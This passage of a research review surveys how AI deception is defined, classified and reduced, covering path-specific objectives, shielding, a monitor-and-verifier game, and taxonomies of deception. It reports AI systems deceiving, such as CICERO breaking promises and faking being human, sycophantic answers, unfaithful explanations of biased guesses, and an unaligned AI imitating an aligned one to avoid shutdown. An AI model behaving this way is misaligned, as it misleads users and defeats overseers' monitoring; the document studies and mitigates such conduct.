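A formal definition can also serve as a check during training. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tests two remedies. The first, path-specific objectives, removes the arrow from the deceiver's decision to the target's while the deceiver learns. In the war game, the signaller has nothing to gain from bluffing and learns to defend only when strong.

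The second remedy, shielding, starts from a policy known to be safe. The algorithm looks for policies that score higher, checks each against the three conditions in every possible situation, and rejects any policy that deceives in at least one situation.

They compared the remedies in the war game and in a second game, where the target bets on one of three numbers that only the signaller can see. The signaller usually earns something when the target bets correctly, but one time in ten it can earn more by making the target bet on the wrong number. Without a remedy, the signaller learned to deceive in both games. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both. Removing the arrow worked in the war game but left the signaller with nothing to learn in the second, where it can only earn by influencing the target. Training an agent this way would stop it from deceiving people, but also from learning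 to teach or persuade them.

Sahbane and colleagues present their small experiment as a proof of concept, which seems right. Each game lasted a single round, the target's policy was fixed, and the best policies were simple enough to work out on paper. In a realistic environment, checking every situation would quickly become impractical, and shielding needs a safe policy to start with.

Researchers have since tested language models for deception using different methods. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) introduces belief misalignment, a measure of deception that matched human judgements better than four earlier measures. Training models to reduce belief misalignment in multi-turn conversations significantly reduced their deception.

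Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) return to game theory in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. In their game, an agent does a task, a monitor reads the full record of what the agent did and earns points for exposing deception, and a verifier checks the monitor's accusations. The agent receives a penalty for each confirmed accusation. They prove that if the verifier is perfect and the penalties outweigh the gains from deceiving, the agent is honest in every equilibrium. The result still holds if the verifier makes some errors, as long as the monitor still scores highest by reporting accurately and the penalties remain large enough.

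In tests on role-playing, search and online shopping, the method reduced deception more than the alternatives did, without hurting task performance. It also worked when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. It is much closer to practical use than the toy games, partly because nobody has to write out the possible beliefs in advance. The drawback is that it relies on a language model to judge what counts as deception, whereas Sahbane and colleagues could check three exact conditions.

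### The five categories under the three conditions

The 2023 paper by Ward and colleagues cites the *Deceptive AI* volume as a whole and three other chapters in it, but not the survey by name. It doesn't discuss the survey's five categories, and the survey predates the paper's three conditions. Neither work makes the comparison below, which relies on what the category names suggest.

Tricking and calculating fit the conditions best. When a convoy drives through a decoy, the observer wrongly believes that the decoy is the destination. The planner chose the route to create that belief, and would have taken the shortest one if the observer had been certain to make the mistake anyway. The thief who thinks the doors open at random also has a false belief, which the defender deliberately exploits.

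Obfuscation is less clear, because it may leave the target in doubt without any false belief. Whether it counts as deception can depend on what the target is able to do. An observer who responds to an ambiguous route by waiting doesn't act as though any destination is certain, so the second condition fails. If the same observer has to send an assassin somewhere and always picks the same place, the guess counts as a belief under the behavioural test. It seems wrong to call the driver a deceiver merely because the observer ran out of time. Sobel's definition handles this better. Under it, the ambiguous route is deceptive whether the observer waits or guesses, because a direct route would have given the observer more accurate beliefs.

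Imitation raises the question of whose intention counts. In the shutdown game, an unaligned AI imitates an aligned one and itself meets all three conditions. A simple chatbot probably doesn't, because it would write the same replies if its user were already convinced that it was human. By the test, it therefore doesn't intend to convince anyone, though its designer may well have intended to. Shkolnikov similarly attributes the deceptive objective in fraud committed with a language model to the human, unless the model itself selects misleading behaviour for its expected effect. The 2023 definition excludes the companion robot because nobody planned its owner's mistake.

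Causal games can handle some reframing, since none of the conditions for deception requires a false statement. They have more difficulty when the deceiver changes which game the target thinks it is playing, for example by presenting a negotiation as a friendly chat, because a causal game gives both players the same graph. A modeller could add a variable for whether the conversation is a negotiation, but a target choosing its best response would then allow for that possibility, which the target of a successful reframing doesn't do. Hypergames fit these cases better, because each player has its own version of the game. In what Trencsenyi and colleagues call a second-level hypergame, at least one player also knows that the versions may differ. If that player is the deceiver, it can plan around the target's mistake.

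## How later research has used the survey

At least four later papers cite the survey. Of these, only Cates and colleagues use its categories, classifying their door-controlling defender as "calculating". The other three cite it in passing. Safety researchers have mostly defined and classified deception in their own ways.

### Citations in passing

Park and colleagues describe AI systems that learned to deceive while playing games such as poker and *Diplomacy*, and refer readers to the survey for earlier examples. They don't discuss the survey's categories.

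Sarkadi, Mei and Awad cite the survey for the view that deceptive AI today depends more on human perception than on a machine's intentions. For their own study of deliberate deception, they asked 424 people in the United States to judge humans or machines that deceive in jobs such as secretary, lawyer and government spokesperson. One imaginary marketing machine never gives false information, but creates misleading advertisements that exploit mistakes customers are likely to make. This would be a good example of reframing, though Sarkadi, Mei and Awad don't use the term.

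In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite the survey for the same point about perception. They questioned 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States who had already come across answers they considered deceptive. Although the researchers included Sarkadi, Masters's co-editor, they found no well-established taxonomy of deceptive responses and made their own. Of the users, 54% reported oversimplified answers, 47% outdated information, 40% factual errors, 27% misleading implications and 16% fabricated stories.

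These labels describe what is wrong with an answer, while the survey's categories seem to describe how a deceiver works. An outdated answer fits none of the five categories, and it is doubtful whether it is deception, except in Bell and Whaley's very wide sense.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), also safety researchers, discuss deception in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* but don't cite the survey. They report broad agreement that a deceiver intends to cause a belief it thinks is false, which overlooks Bell and Whaley's definition. They cite Park and colleagues, who also cite them. By 2023 safety researchers had their own literature on deception, and the survey was peripheral to it.

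Masters has since studied deception from the target's side. Masters, Sarkadi and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Deception*, report on a workshop that examined 21 factors known to help deceivers fool people. They concentrate on two: repeating a falsehood through several channels, and using feelings such as trust, ego and urgency to push people into acting against their own interests. They hope to build an AI system that models a fallible human observer and warns when somebody may be deceiving it.

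### The hidden defender

Cates and colleagues started from honeypots, fake computer systems that lure attackers away from real ones. A network designer normally sets up a honeypot in advance and waits for an attack. Cates and colleagues wanted a defender that could respond to the attacker's moves without the attacker knowing that the defender existed.

In their example, a thief has a map of a showroom and knows where the diamond is, but doesn't know that a defender controls the doors. If the thief wanders off course, the defender steers them towards a different trap room.

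To plan ahead, the defender has to guess what the thief will do. It assumes that the thief usually makes good moves but sometimes makes bad ones:

probability of a move ∝ exp(κ × value of the move to the thief)

A larger κ means fewer mistakes. At each step the defender either does nothing or picks one of the outcomes the thief already considers possible. It tries to minimise the thief's total reward, and a thief in a trap room gets nothing.

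The defender also has to avoid arousing suspicion, so it may interfere only for a limited number of steps, which Cates and colleagues call its budget. They imagine a thief who at first considers two hypotheses equally likely. The first is that the thief's picture of the building is right, and the second is that the thief understands nothing and any position could follow any other. The budget is the length of the shortest possible sequence of events that the second hypothesis would explain better than the first.

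This is meant to be a cautious limit, but it misses a suspicion that Cates and colleagues themselves describe, where the thief notices that the same door keeps opening. Suppose the showroom has 16 positions and the thief's room has three doors. Each time a door opens, that outcome had a chance of 1/3 under the thief's original picture but only 1/16 under the alternative, so the same door could open a hundred times and the thief would only become surer that the doors were random. A human burglar would probably also consider that somebody has fixed one of the doors. If the thief compares that possibility with random doors, again starting from even odds, the thief should favour the fixed door by 27 to 1 after the same door has opened four times.

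Cates and colleagues tested the method in four kinds of small artificial world. On the three smallest sizes of a simple grid, the defender cut the attacker's expected reward by roughly half to two-thirds. In two worlds with fewer obstacles, the defender could guarantee a trap whenever planning finished within the 30-minute limit, which it did on all but the two largest grids in one of these worlds.

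They use the word "calculating" only when comparing their defender with earlier work. They first class the defender as using dissimulation alone, because it hides its own existence and doesn't state anything false. They then call it calculating because, unlike the attacker, it knows that there is a defender and that some of the rooms are traps. So "calculating" adds the source of the defender's advantage to a description of what it hides.

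The method requires the ignorance that the label describes, although none of the mathematics or experiments depends on the label itself. An attacker who doesn't know about the defender won't change plans to outwit it, so the defender can treat the attacker as part of the environment. This turns a two-player game into an ordinary single-agent planning problem, which is much easier to solve. Cates and colleagues make this argument without mentioning the category.

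They also seem to credit the wrong paper. They attribute the categories to "Masters, Kirley, and Smith (2021)", which is listed in their references as a paper on extended goal recognition. The survey has its own entry, dated 2020, and they cite it elsewhere as part of the literature on deceptive path-planning. This is probably a slip, since "calculating" is one of the five names in the survey's abstract. The only published use of a category therefore lacks a citation to the survey as its source.

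### How safety researchers define and sort deception

Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The word "systematic" excludes isolated mistakes. The "outcome other than the truth" is whatever training rewarded instead, such as winning a game, pleasing a user or predicting how a text continues. The definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals, though Park and colleagues consider in an appendix whether these best explain its behaviour. For managing risk, they think it is enough that people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human.

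Park and colleagues divide deception by language models into four kinds. In strategic deception, the model deceives because it has reasoned that this will help it reach a goal. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, and imitation is repeating common errors in the training data. In unfaithful reasoning, the model gives an explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. They admit that the last three are debatable, since the model may not "know" that it is misleading anyone.

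Imitation is the most doubtful case of deception. A model trained to predict text is always optimised for something other than truth, even when its answers are correct. Park and colleagues reply that they mean cases where imitation reliably leads a model away from the truth. That is reasonable, but it makes deception very hard to distinguish from ordinary error in the training data.

The 2025 survey *AI Deception* describes deception as an exchange between a signaller and a receiver. The signaller sends a signal, and the receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

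1. The receiver's action benefits the signaller, or could benefit it.
2. The action is a rational response to what the receiver believes.
3. The receiver's belief doesn't match the signaller's belief.

The third condition refers to what the signaller believes, which is odd in a definition intended to set mental states aside. It also allows the receiver's belief to be true. Suppose a chatbot estimates that a user's business will fail, but tells the user it will succeed because users give encouraging answers better ratings. The user gives the answer a high rating, and the business does well. This meets all three conditions, but it isn't deception under Carson's definition because the user never believed anything false. Requiring a benefit excludes hallucination, meaning made-up or unfaithful output from which the system gains nothing.

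The 2025 survey sorts deception by where it occurs in the system's operation. Behavioural signalling covers misleading outputs, internal process deception concerns the model's reasoning, and goal-environment deception concerns its objectives and surroundings.

*Lies We Can See* applies Whaley's tactics and two other older schemes to its agents in social games. One scheme comes from Whiten and Byrne (1988), who studied deception in primates, and the other from Buller and Burgoon (1996), who studied conversation. Whiten and Byrne's scheme sorts behaviour by its purpose. An agent that calls an emergency meeting to disrupt the group is using a "social tool", and one that answers an accusation by accusing somebody else is deflecting. Buller and Burgoon's scheme covers only speech and distinguishes saying something false from withholding something relevant.

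Sycophancy is a useful example for comparing these schemes. In one experiment that Park and colleagues describe, researchers gave language models a short biography of a user and then asked a political question. The models tended to give the opinion that someone with that background would be likely to hold, such as support for gun control when the user was a Democrat. This tendency was stronger in larger models.

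| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where sycophancy fits |
|---|---|---|
| The survey's five categories | The deceiver's manner, named after human traits | Imitating, or reframing if the model relies on selected truths |
| Park and colleagues | Why the output departs from the truth | A kind of its own |
| The 2025 survey | Where in the system the deception occurs | Behavioural signalling |
| Whiten and Byrne | The purpose of the behaviour | False image |
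| Whaley | Whether the deceiver hides or shows | Simulation, since the model shows false agreement |
| Buller and Burgoon | How a speaker handles information | Falsification or concealment, depending on what the model believes and leaves out |

Only Park and colleagues and the 2025 survey classify sycophancy themselves. The other placements follow from the definitions or, for the five categories, from their names. "Imitating" fits the gun control example fairly well, because the model passes for someone who shares the user's politics. But it misses the distinctive feature of sycophancy, that a different user would have got a different answer. Buller and Burgoon's scheme has a worse problem, because it counts a statement as falsification only if the speaker believes it is false, and a language model may have no settled opinion on gun control to misrepresent.

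### Whether the categories fit learned behaviour

Cates and colleagues' defender, the convoys and the robot squirrels were all designed to deceive. Language models usually pick up deception during training, often against their developers' wishes. Categories suited to deception that designers intended might therefore fit language models poorly.

Learned deception predates 2020, however. In 2017 a team at Meta trained a system to negotiate with people over a set of items. It learned to feign interest in items it didn't want, so that it could later give them up and appear to compromise. The team wrote that it had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". The word "deceive" is apt, since a human negotiator who did this would be tricking the other side.

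Meta's later system CICERO, which plays *Diplomacy*, gives examples of two of the survey's categories, tricking and imitating. Its developers tried to make it honest, partly by training it on a truthful subset of their data. Playing as France, CICERO tricked England by promising to help defend the North Sea after agreeing with Germany to invade it. In another game, CICERO went offline for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it imitated a human by replying that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

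Reframing also describes some learned behaviour. In another experiment, researchers asked a language model which of two people was trying to buy drugs, and varied the people's race and gender. The model's guess depended on race and gender, but its explanations cited other details, such as who had been asking about prices. The model gave a reason that people might accept instead of giving the real one.

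The best reply to the objection is that the categories describe what happens between deceiver and target, whatever produced the behaviour. Bell and Whaley could put insects and generals in the same table even though the insects' deception evolved without a designer, and the categories can apply to trained behaviour for the same reason.

This reply works less well for calculating and obfuscating. Anyone can read the defender's program and see what information it has about the doors, but it is much harder to tell whether a language model has exploited information it has or merely produced a misleading sentence. A vague answer might hide a goal, or the model might lack an answer.

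The categories also don't show how to change learned behaviour. Engineers can't remove deception from a trained model by deleting one part, as they can with a planner that chooses deceptive routes. Sorting deception by its cause is more helpful here. If a model repeats common misconceptions, the obvious place to look is its training data. If it learned to bluff in competitive games, Park and colleagues suggest training it on cooperative ones.

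Responsibility is also harder to assign. When Zhan and colleagues asked ChatGPT users who was responsible for its misleading answers, 50% chose its designers and 21% chose ChatGPT itself, though the designers presumably never intended to mislead users.
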